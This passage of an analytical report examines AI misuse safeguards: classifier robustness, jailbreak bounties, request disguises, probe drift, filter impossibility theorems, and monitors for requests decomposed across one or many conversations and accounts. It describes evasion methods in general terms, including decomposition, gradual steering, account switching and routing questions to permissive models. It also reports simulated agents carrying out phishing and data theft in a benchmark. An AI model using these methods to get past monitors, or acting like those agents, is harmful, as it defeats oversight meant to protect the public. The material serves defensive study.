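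The final system costs far less to run than the old classifiers. Costs in the table are relative to those classifiers, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot in the 2025 tests. The final system costs 3.5% as much, so it adds about 0.8%, close to the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The evidence on vulnerabilities is much weaker because so few were found. The intervals are calculated as if every attempt were an independent trial with the same small chance of success. For the final system, the upper limit is 5.6 expected vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, or 28 per million. If the expected number were higher, one or no vulnerabilities would be found less than 2.5% of the time. The final system's interval therefore overlaps most of the interval for the separate classifiers.

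Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. The two systems had 14 serious vulnerabilities between them. If they were equally robust, the final system would have had no more than one of the 14 about 15% of the time, because it received fewer attempts. Combining all three systems that read the prompt and answer together gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. A gap at least this large in their favour would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that reading both helps, but little evidence of which of the three systems is the most robust.

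Even these calculations depend on the rounds being comparable. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two rounds, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria. This help probably made those rounds harder for the classifiers. But Anthropic reduced the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, so participants may have submitted fewer of them.

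The refusal rates are also easy to misread. The 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025 was the increase in refusals over an unprotected chatbot when classifiers for chemical weapons were tested on 5,000 conversations. That is 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The 0.073% in the table is the refusal rate on real traffic for a later version of the separate classifiers, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that the final system reduced refusals by 87%, but this compares the system's 0.05% with the old 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073%, the reduction is about a third, and the first cascade had a lower refusal rate than the final system.

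### Universal jailbreaks outside the bounty programme

The bounty participants found four methods that got answers to all eight questions past the separate classifiers, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. They found one method that did the same against the single exchange classifier, and none that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions past the first cascade. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme therefore measures what its participants can do with the time and rewards on offer, and more skilled or better-equipped people may do better.

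This also limits what we can conclude from the final system's record. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it after about 1,700 hours of testing. In June 2026, the US government ordered access to two newer Claude models suspended because of a jailbreak. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The company described the June jailbreak as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Outsiders cannot check that description without knowing how many questions the jailbreak worked on.

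The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), however, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Claude. That finding covers nearly three years of work, so it doesn't assess any single version of the classifiers.

### Worse answers to disguised requests

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguising a request lowers the quality of the answer, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without any disguise. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one method of disguising the question and answer, and to 49% under another. One likely reason is that the chatbot has to work out the disguised question and write in an unusual form while solving the problem.

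The loss is larger than it first appears, because guessing among four options gives 25%. If the chatbot knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

By this estimate, the chatbot answered about 66% of the ordinary questions correctly without guessing, but only 10% under the first disguise and 32% under the second. If errors were independent, the drop in accuracy from 74.2% to 49% would reduce the chance of success in a task that requires five correct answers in a row from about 22% to 3%. A non-expert user would also have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

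But the protection is partial. The second disguise preserved about three times as much knowledge as the first, so attackers can probably find others that preserve even more. An expert who needs help with only one step can also check the answer and discard a bad one. Neither disguise made the answer impossible to interpret without its prompt, so these figures do not measure how much knowledge is lost in the attacks that exchange classifiers were mainly designed to stop.

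### Probes after a model update

Unlike a separate text classifier, a probe has weights that fit the activations of one particular model, and an update to that model can change what the activations mean. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied this problem with toxic-comment classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. They trained each classifier once, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update.

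Adding noise of size $\sigma = 0.02$ to each number reduced the AUC from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. But the classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they made 72% of their errors with a confidence above 0.8. A company that monitored only confidence might therefore miss the failure, and would need fresh labelled texts to detect it.

The paper describes this noise as a shift of about 1 degree in the direction of the embedding, but its own formula gives a much larger angle. Each embedding has 896 numbers and a total length of 1. Independent noise in all of them adds up to a length of about $0.02\sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, so the shift is

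$$\theta \approx \arctan(0.6) \approx 31^\circ$$

*Latent Undertow* found that the activations of different prompts in another model were about 35 degrees apart on average. A shift of 31 degrees is therefore nearly as large as the shift from using a different prompt, so it isn't surprising that the classifiers failed.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they moved every embedding by the same amount in one direction. This result is harder to explain, because with a linear classifier the move should add nearly the same amount to every score and leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged. The experiment used two small models and a single random seed, and the researchers list the size of the shifts in real updates as unknown. Their advice to retrain such classifiers and test them on labelled data after every update still seems sensible.

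### What a weaker filter cannot catch

A classifier has to use less computing power than the chatbot it guards, or screening would at least double the computation needed for every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference limits what a filter can guarantee. Their main theorem is that, for some possible chatbots, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the chatbot can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

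The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. One version hides the message behind the number

$$x^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where $N$ is the product of two large prime numbers. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can calculate this number quickly. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square $x$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. A chatbot with enough time for $t$ steps could open the puzzle, but a much faster filter could not. In the proof, the puzzle is also hidden in text that looks like an innocent prompt, so blocking everything suspicious would block innocent users too.

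The theorem shows only that such a chatbot can exist. Ball and colleagues concede that the one in their proof may be contrived, and the proof relies on the unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles are secure. If that assumption holds, the theorem rules out a general guarantee for prompt filters that use little compute, but it doesn't show how often people could evade a filter on a real chatbot.

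A second theorem covers filters that read the answer together with the prompt, as an exchange classifier does. It holds even if the filter uses more computing time than the chatbot, but it assumes that neither has access to the standard that determines which answers are harmful. The theorem therefore matters much more for answers whose harm is hard to recognise than for those a trained reader would recognise as harmful at once.

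Both theorems concern filters without access to the chatbot's internal activity, so they do not directly apply to activation probes. If a chatbot has to decode a disguised request before answering it, the decoded request may be detectable in its activations. Anthropic argues that this makes probes harder to fool than classifiers that read only text. But Kramár and colleagues found that their improved probes, which read only the prompt, did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

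## Requests spread over one conversation

An exchange classifier can catch harm that appears only when a prompt and its answer are read together. Several exchanges can also be harmful together even if each is acceptable alone. A user can get a disallowed result this way by splitting the task into parts (decomposition) or by making each message go slightly further than the last (gradual steering).

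### Decomposition and gradual steering

The two invented conversations below are with a tutoring bot that isn't allowed to write whole essays. Both end with a complete essay on school uniforms.

| Message | Decomposition | Gradual steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest a thesis statement about school uniforms. | What makes a good introduction? |
| 2 | Write a sample paragraph about their cost. | Improve the first sentence of mine. |
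| 3 | Write a sample paragraph about bullying. | Rewrite the whole introduction. |
| 4 | Write a closing paragraph. | Carry on in the same style to the end. |

In the first conversation, the student could send the messages in almost any order, and none of them asks for an essay. The order matters in the second conversation because the bot might well have refused to write the essay at the start, but once it has rewritten the introduction, writing the rest seems a small step. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a series of checks for such conversations, describes a known attack that starts innocently and then uses the chatbot's own replies to steer it.

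Gradual steering eventually produces a request for something disallowed, which a classifier may catch, but decomposition need not produce one at all. Even with steering, the last message may look harmless by itself, as "Carry on in the same style to the end" does. *TRACE* (2026) provides a scale for rating whole conversations, with a separate level for conversations that are clearly heading towards harm but in which a helpful answer to the latest message would still be harmless. The student's third message is roughly at that level.

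For *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models without product filters. They found that between 8% and 88% of attacks spread over several messages succeeded, depending on the model. Their employer, Cisco, sells AI security products.

### What a single message cannot reveal

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition formally. A user with a disallowed goal $h$ sends the requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$. If $\models$ means "achieves", then

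$$q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h$$

The union of the requests achieves the goal, but no single request does. For the tutoring bot, $h$ is a complete essay and $k$ is 4. The definition would still apply if the user added unrelated requests about algebra or French verbs, because the union would still contain all the parts of the essay.

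A classifier that reads one message at a time lacks the information to detect a request spread over a conversation. Suppose 1,000 students send a tutoring bot the same message, "Write a closing paragraph about school uniforms." The bot has already written the rest of the essay for 50 of them, and the other 950 wrote the rest themselves. Because the messages are identical, the classifier has to give them all the same score. It can flag all of them, which makes its recall and false-positive rate both 100%, or none of them, which makes both 0%. Its AUC is 0.5, and a larger model or better training data would not change that.

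The chance that any one of these students is getting a whole essay is 5%, which is the best estimate the message allows. A monitor that also reads the earlier messages can pick out the 50. Pramod and colleagues express the general case with $m_t$ as the latest message:

$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0, \qquad P(h \mid m_1, \dots, m_t) \to 1$$

Real messages usually contain a few hints, such as "make it match the paragraphs you wrote". A better classifier can infer more from these hints, but it cannot recover information that the message doesn't contain.

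Combining the scores of single messages doesn't solve the problem either, so the monitor has to judge the texts together. If each of the four requests scores 0.05, their average is 0.05, which is also the average for a student who asks for help with four different essays. *Cognitive Firewall* cites an analysis that came to the same conclusion about averages.

### Judging the messages together

A whole-conversation monitor does this by reading everything up to the latest message. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful stories told through series of harmless-looking images, recommends extending input screening to all the user's inputs so far, kept in order, and judging their accumulated meaning before generating each new image. *THRD* (2026) also looks for patterns in the order of the messages, such as topics that become more sensitive or earlier steps that lead towards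 a harmful goal. It checks each answer as well, because a partly helpful answer can be a sign that the conversation is moving towards harm.

Reading everything again after each message is expensive. With $N$ messages of average length $\ell$, a monitor that reads each message once processes $N\ell$ tokens, but one that starts from the beginning every time processes

$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \ell\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

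A classifier that reprocesses the whole conversation at each new message handles 15.5 times as much text over 30 messages of equal length as one that processes each message once. It can avoid much of this repetition by storing its calculations for earlier text, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford published their benchmark for monitors on AI agents in October 2026. One part covers decomposition, and another covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads.

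The decomposition part takes its user messages from an earlier dataset, DecomposedHarm, which contains 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, all split into steps. The harmful tasks have 3 to 13 requests each, with a median of 7. Google's model Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote everything else, including the agent's replies, its calls to 25 imaginary tools and the tools' results. The harmful conversations average about 30 messages. Second versions of them, with harmless requests mixed in, average about 42.

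The researchers gave a general-purpose language model different parts of each conversation and asked it to rate them for harm as the conversation unfolded. The table shows the results with Gemma as the monitor. To measure recall, they set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The last column gives the share of harmful conversations in which the monitor's first flag came at the right time (the measure is explained below).

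| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Recall | Well-timed first flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent behind all the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another step selects from the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

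Reading the whole conversation cut the monitor's miss rate for harmful conversations from 22% to 4%. This approach seems to help consistently, because the AUC rose by 0.03 to 0.09 with all nine models tested both ways. A model with only 2 billion parameters caught 88% of the harmful conversations that had no extra requests mixed in, compared with 69% when it read only the current message. Mixing in harmless requests lowered the Gemma monitors' recall by at most 5 percentage points.

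Two features of the benchmark help explain how a monitor that reads only the current message can reach an AUC of 0.90, when identical messages would give 0.5. The current message is the agent's, and in it the agent typically announces what it is about to do. Many of the steps are also harmful by themselves. In 60% of the harmful conversations that the researchers could label for timing, the agent did something concretely harmful before it reached the final goal. The tutoring example has no such step. No monitor in the benchmark screened single user messages, so the 0.90 doesn't estimate how well a classifier could do that.

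One set of the benchmark's monitors read all the user's messages and the tools' results but none of the agent's replies, which is closer to input screening over a whole conversation. With the simplest instructions, such a monitor had a recall of 94%, so most of the evidence was available without the replies.

Guard models did less well. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard read whole conversations and caught 83% and 69% of the harmful ones that contained no extra requests. Gemma caught 97.5% of the same conversations when it read them in full and 81% when it read only the agent's current message. Replacing Llama Guard's standard list of harms with one written for the benchmark raised its recall to about 90%. A company that already uses a guard model might gain from adjusting its list of harms, but a longer input may not be enough to make the model connect the parts.

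### Flagging at the right time

A flag anywhere in a harmful conversation counts toward the recall figures, whether it comes on the first message or after the harm is done. Timing matters for agents because some actions, such as sending stolen data to someone, can't be undone.

Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harmful stretch for each conversation. It begins at message $a$, where the agent first commits to a harmful action, and ends at message $b$, where it carries out the final goal. If $s_t$ is the monitor's score at message $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the first flag comes at

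$$t^* = \min\{t : s_t \geq \tau\}$$

and counts as well timed only if $a \leq t^* \leq b$. In one of the published conversations, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25 and passes on stolen data at message 68. The harmful stretch runs from 25 to 68, so a flag on the draft is too early. The median stretch is 10 messages long. For the tutoring bot, which may write single paragraphs, the stretch would contain only the closing paragraph.

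The best Gemma monitor raised its first flag during the harmful stretch in only half of the harmful conversations. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test conversations. When they set the threshold on separate harmless conversations, the share fell to 38%. The first flag came too early in 52% of the harmful conversations and too late in 2%, and the monitor never flagged the other 8%.

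The researchers examined 21 of the early flags, from three monitors, and only one had no good reason behind it. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which the labelling rules deliberately leave out of the harmful stretch. In the other two cases, the label was a few steps late. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model chose where each harmful stretch starts. A second model, given 40 of the conversations, chose exactly the same message in 27.

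The measure particularly penalizes the monitor that rates the intent behind all the tasks, which scored 17%. This monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. The measure counts such flags as too early, although input screening is meant to catch requests before the agent acts. When the researchers moved these flags to the agent's next message, the share of well-timed flags rose to 41%.

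The effect of an early flag depends on the response it triggers. If the flag ends the conversation, a student who asks for a thesis statement could lose access to the tutoring bot because other students who asked for one later got whole essays. A milder response would do less damage. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) can let a message pass or choose from eleven interventions, including adding a caveat, asking the user's purpose, limiting the answer's detail and refusing. In the paper's example, a user alternates between asking about parental controls and asking how to monitor someone's text messages secretly. The monitor intervened on the two requests about secret monitoring and let the other three messages pass. One chosen example is weak evidence of accuracy, but it shows that a monitor can take earlier messages into account without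 treating every later one as harmful.

### When the agent refuses

A monitor that flags early will also flag conversations in which no harm follows. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues copied 548 harmful conversations up to the first harmful step and had Gemma write a refusal in place of that step. With most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The monitors' thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations.

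These monitors almost always scored the refusals as safe, but they had already flagged something earlier in the conversation. The monitor that rated overall intent, however, misjudged the refusals. It flagged between 82% and 99% of the conversations with nine of the ten models, and typically scored the refusal itself 8 or 9 out of 10. It seems to have counted a refusal that mentions fraud as further evidence that the tasks were fraudulent.

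Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. This definition is reasonable for a monitor meant to stop the agent, since the flag prevents nothing and uses up reviewers' time. But the user was still pursuing a harmful goal, so the flag could be useful in a later review of the account, as with the refused requests in Karne's test.

### A budget of one false alarm in ten

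All the recall figures are for monitors allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, and a chatbot that cut off one in ten honest users would be close to useless. Anthropic's final system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. In a million harmless conversations, a 10% rate would produce up to 100,000 false alarms, and a 0.05% rate would produce about 500.

The benchmark's monitors often could not meet a stricter limit on the share of harmless conversations flagged. Scores run from 1 to 10, so if 5% of harmless conversations get a 10, any threshold that flags anything also flags that 5%. With a limit of 2%, five of the six main Gemma results (three monitors on two kinds of attack) had no usable threshold. The 78% recall for the current message alone is fragile even with a limit of 10%. When the researchers resampled the conversations to estimate the uncertainty, 12% of the samples had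 no threshold that met that limit.

Claude Haiku 4.5's result gives some idea of how many harmful conversations a monitor might miss at a stricter setting. When it monitored the whole conversation, it caught 55% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. The researchers ran it on only a quarter of the data, with fewer than 150 harmless conversations, so its true false-positive rate could still be about 2%. The full test set, with 525 harmless conversations, is also too small to check a production setting. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a monitor would raise about 0.26 false alarms on average, and one that raised none could still have a true rate of up to 0.6%.

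A 10% limit is more realistic for the first stage of a cascade, and Anthropic's first cascade escalated about that share of traffic. A first stage that catches 96% of harmful conversations would be valuable if it used little enough compute to run on all traffic and the second stage could clear nearly all the false alarms. The benchmark didn't test this combination.

### Synthetic conversations and fixed requests

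Gemma wrote every reply and tool result in the decomposition conversations, so the monitors may have responded to patterns in its writing that real conversations lack. The researchers also showed Gemma the harmful goal, because the separate requests were often too ambiguous to answer sensibly. As a result, the simulated agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user asked for it, which could make the harm easier to spot. To check this, they regenerated 50 of the conversations without showing Gemma the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of the new versions, compared with 42 of the originals, so showing Gemma the goal probably made little difference to detection.

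A larger gap is that no user in the benchmark tries to evade the monitor. The requests are fixed, so no user revises one after the monitor flags it. Pramod and colleagues state that good results are not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary.

In a small experiment, Gemma had up to five attempts to rewrite the agent's explanations in each of 40 conversations that the monitor had flagged. The harmful actions and the user's requests stayed the same. Only two of the 40 conversations got past the monitor that rated overall intent. But a real user controls the requests and not the agent's explanations. That user could reword the requests, leave out a revealing step or continue in a new conversation, where the monitor would have no earlier messages to read.

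## Requests spread over many conversations

The student who wants a whole essay from the tutoring bot could also request it in four parts on four different days, each time in a new conversation. A monitor that checks each conversation separately would see four ordinary homework questions. To connect them, it needs a record of each user's earlier messages and a way to select which ones to check, since there may be hundreds.

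### Permitted pieces and forbidden wholes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter on separate texts can solve this problem. Let $P$ be the set of texts that a company permits. A forbidden text $w$ consists of pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that combines them:

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n), \qquad e_i \in P \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad w \notin P$$

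In the essay example, the pieces are the thesis statement and the paragraphs, and the structure is their order. The filter can check that each piece belongs to $P$, but it can't check the order, because the student supplies that outside the filter.

The student can get around stricter rules by asking for smaller pieces. If the chatbot may not write sample paragraphs, the student can ask for sentences, and eventually for single words or letters. A chatbot that may not produce those is useless. In principle, two permitted answers are enough to convey any text, because a series of ones and zeros can represent it.

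Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make every forbidden text easy to obtain. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. To request an essay letter by letter, for example, the user must already know its text. The practical risk comes from larger pieces that contain knowledge the user lacks but that the user can still combine. Glukhov and colleagues recommend assessing that risk case by case.

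A company can rule out dangerous combinations of answers in advance only if its chatbot is limited to pre-approved answers, and even 30 of those have $2^{30}$ possible combinations, more than a billion. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend standard computer-security measures, including access controls and user monitoring. Recording all of a user's messages lets the company check the pieces of a request together, but the record doesn't include pieces obtained elsewhere, so the student could still get the closing paragraph from another company's chatbot.

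### How well a guard model recognises the pieces

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to detect the pieces of a split-up request. They generated thousands of biology questions and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. A language model then split these questions into parts. Safeguarded models gave away more information when the questions were split.

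For comparison, the researchers split up questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Leading chatbots almost always answer these questions. The table gives the AUC of the guard model Llama Guard 3 8B in telling the two groups apart, first for split-up requests and then for ordinary jailbreak prompts.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 8B | Split-up requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
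| Off the shelf | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Trained on the same kind of data | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The off-the-shelf model did little better than guessing at recognising split-up requests. Training helped, but the training and test examples came from the same source, which favoured the model. Even with that advantage, the trained model was only slightly better at recognising split-up requests than the untrained model was at recognising jailbreaks.

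Both groups of questions concern hazardous subjects, so this test is harder than separating misuse from everyday conversation. It may also be closer to what a biology filter has to do. Each part inherits the label of the question it came from, even if the part is an ordinary textbook question. Better training can't fix those cases, just as it can't help a classifier separate identical requests for a closing paragraph.

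### Keeping the most suspicious messages

The simplest stateful monitor reads a window of the user's most recent messages. Brown and colleagues assumed that their monitor could read about 30. This works while many of the recent messages belong to the harmful task, but if harmless messages outnumber them, the earlier parts of the task drop out of the window.

Their alternative is a buffer that selects messages by suspicion instead of age:

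1. The trained Llama Guard scores each message on its own.
2. The buffer keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring messages, however old they are.
3. When a new message arrives, a language model reads the buffer, starting with the most suspicious message, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

Suppose a student has sent a tutoring bot 100 messages. Four, spread evenly through the history, ask for parts of an essay, and the other 96 are about French verbs. The table shows estimates of how many of the four essay requests each monitor would read, assuming that the scores for the essay requests and the French messages follow bell curves of equal width.

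| What the monitor reads | Essay requests included, on average |
|---|---|
| The last 30 messages | 1.2 of 4 |
| The 30 highest scores, with an AUC of 0.60 | 1.7 of 4 |
| The 30 highest scores, with an AUC of 0.76 | 2.7 of 4 |
| The 30 highest scores, with an AUC of 1 | 4 of 4 |

The buffer therefore still depends on the classifier that scores single messages. But that classifier only has to rank an essay request above most of the student's other messages, even if it doesn't classify the request as a violation.

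Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 messages each. When the trained Llama Guard read the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single messages to 0.79 for users. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Brown and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the stronger model's better reasoning over the messages it is given.

The simulated histories appear to contain randomly selected harmful requests rather than successive parts of one plan. If so, the test mostly measured whether a user had sent many suspicious messages, and it may understate how much a monitor gains from linking the parts of a plan.

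### Why harmless traffic still causes trouble

A long history also gives an honest user more chances to look suspicious. If 5% of harmless messages get a high score by accident, a student with 40 messages would have about two in the buffer, while a student with 400 would have about 20, enough to fill two-thirds of it. Brown and colleagues found that adding many harmless messages still sharply increased false alarms with every classifier they tested.

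They also published the precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct, with the thresholds set to catch 90% of harmful cases.

| Share of harmful messages | Precision, single messages | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer's precision barely changes as harmless traffic grows, but it is low throughout. At 17.4%, about five of every six flags are wrong. (The paper lists these wrong flags under "FPR", the usual abbreviation for false-positive rate, but the figures are simply 100% minus the precision. They don't give the share of harmless users that the monitor flags.)

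Even the buffer's apparent stability is uncertain. If one message in 4,000 is harmful and a history contains at most 400 messages, fewer than one misuser in ten would have sent any harmful message. To catch 90% of misusers, a monitor would then have to flag most honest users too, and its precision would be close to the share of misusers in the sample, which the paper doesn't give. The histories behind the table may have been longer, but without those details the bottom rows are weak evidence that the buffer works with so much harmless traffic.

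### How evidence accumulates

Probability theory explains why a long record can be useful even when no message in it is very suspicious. Suppose the odds that a user of the tutoring bot is producing essays for sale are 1 to 100,000. A request for a sample paragraph is twice as likely to come from an essay seller as from an honest student. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio of the message. With a ratio $r_i$ for each message $i$, the odds after $n$ messages are

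$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

After seven such requests, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 2^7 = \frac{128}{100{,}000}$$

This is a probability of about 0.13%. The seven messages have raised the odds 128-fold, but there are still about 780 honest students for every seller with the same record. That doesn't justify blocking them all, though it might justify checking them with a more accurate classifier. The probability passes 50% only with the seventeenth request.

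The calculation assumes that the messages are independent, meaning that once we know whether the user is a seller, one message does not help predict the next. Real messages rarely meet this condition. An honest student working on one assignment may ask for several sample paragraphs in a row. In the extreme case, the seven requests would be no more informative than one, and the odds would be only 2 to 100,000.

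The error can also be in the opposite direction, because multiplying separate ratios, like averaging separate scores, does not account for whether the paragraphs fit together into one essay.

Splitting the record between accounts removes most of the evidence. The next table uses 17 requests, the same prior odds for each account and the independence assumption.

| Number of accounts | Most requests in one account | Highest probability for any account |
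|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 57% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 17 | 1 | 0.002% |

The seller has all 17 answers in every row. If the company could link the two accounts in the second row, it could multiply the evidence from both and get back to 57%.

Deleting old messages has a similar effect. If the seller sends one request a week and the company deletes messages after 30 days, the record never contains more than five of the requests. The probability then stays at about 0.03%, however long the seller continues.

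### Linking accounts to people

The buffer works only if the company can trace messages to a stable identity. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* acknowledges that a determined user could change accounts, but points out that each new account may need its own payment method or verification. Stronger identity checks would make switching harder. Banks already have to verify their customers, which could help a chatbot company establish who is behind an account. A burst of new accounts may also look unusual. The paper doesn't test any of these measures.

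Where accounts cannot be linked, as *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues, a monitor loses the shared history that makes stateful monitoring useful.

One defense is to group messages by content, regardless of who sent them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on AI agents. (Davis Brown is also the first author of the 2025 benchmark.) An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. If the request is suspicious, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together.

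Grouping requests reduces the computation each search needs. If a company has a million stored requests in 5,000 groups, the monitor compares a new request with 5,000 group averages instead of a million texts. The language model rarely reads a group, so the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

In simulated traffic, this monitor caught split-up misuse about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor. During two months of red-teaming, it also caught standard jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. All the harmful tasks concerned cybersecurity, so the 30% improvement may not apply to biology, where harmful and legitimate projects may share more steps.

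The simulations contained 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A company would have to search through far more in practice, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. Similar content is also weak evidence of a shared purpose. If a teacher sets an essay on school uniforms, 30 classmates may send the tutoring bot much the same requests as one essay seller with 30 accounts. The language model that reads the group might not be able to tell the two cases apart, so blocking the whole group could block students who are only doing their homework.

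### Retention and privacy

A stateful monitor requires a company to keep messages it could otherwise delete. The buffer holds at most 30 messages per user, but it selects the ones that look most suspicious. For an honest user, those could include questions about an illness, a crime or a family crisis. Identity checks make the record more useful for detection, but they also link these questions to a verified person, so a leak would do more damage.

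The company could store only the running odds and delete the texts. That would protect privacy better, but nobody could check whether a flag was justified or use a model to assess whether the pieces fit together. Storing summaries of conversations, which Anthropic already uses in its later review, is a compromise. Summaries keep the subject of a request but may lose the detail that connects it to another one.

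Shared accounts cause the opposite problem to divided ones. If 30 pupils use one school account, their requests for sample paragraphs accumulate in the same record. Under the independence assumption, 17 requests from 17 different pupils would push the account past 50%, even though each pupil had asked for only one paragraph. A company therefore needs to know whether an account belongs to one person or an organisation before it applies the threshold.

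Some services also promise not to retain content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave researchers access to Claude in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it and used a zero-data-retention service to hide what they were doing. A monitor that depends on stored messages has little to analyze there, although a classifier can still screen each message as it arrives.

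### The accounts that Anthropic closed

This platform was the first of five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. The investigation started in May, when a classifier blocked every exchange linked to a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic still looked further because of the subject and a connection to a military research institute. It found that the platform served dozens of life-science researchers, and it banned all the accounts it had connected to the operation.

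The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. It also changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic could not see those models' answers in its account records, so its decision to share its findings with other AI developers matters.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic reports that its classifiers confined this work to its weakest models. The company later banned the accounts in all five cases.

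These cases show that account-level review can find connections that are not visible in a single blocked message. They do not test an automatic stateful monitor, because in the chikungunya case it took an investigation to connect the accounts. Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, so they do not show how many similar projects it missed.

The same disclosure gives some evidence that splitting up work also weakens safeguards outside simulations. One user building surveillance software sent Claude ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group developing military drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Linking accounts can therefore add a lot of harmless material to a record, and such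 material made Brown and colleagues' monitors less precise.

Even a complete record may not show what a user intends. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic identified about 35 distinct research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity but could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm. The company describes the people in the five published cases as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. A vaccine project and a weapons project can require many of the same experiments, so a reviewer may also need to know who the researchers are and who oversees their work. Verified access is meant to provide that information.

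## Screening biology and chemistry questions before an answer

A classifier that screens a single question has even less information than a reviewer who can see an account's whole history. Suppose a school's tutoring bot isn't allowed to help with this week's graded quiz on volcanoes, and a pupil asks, "Why do some volcanoes explode?" The topic is obvious, but the question doesn't show whether the pupil is cheating or just curious, how much the pupil already knows, or whether the bot will reply with one sentence or an answer that would earn full marks.

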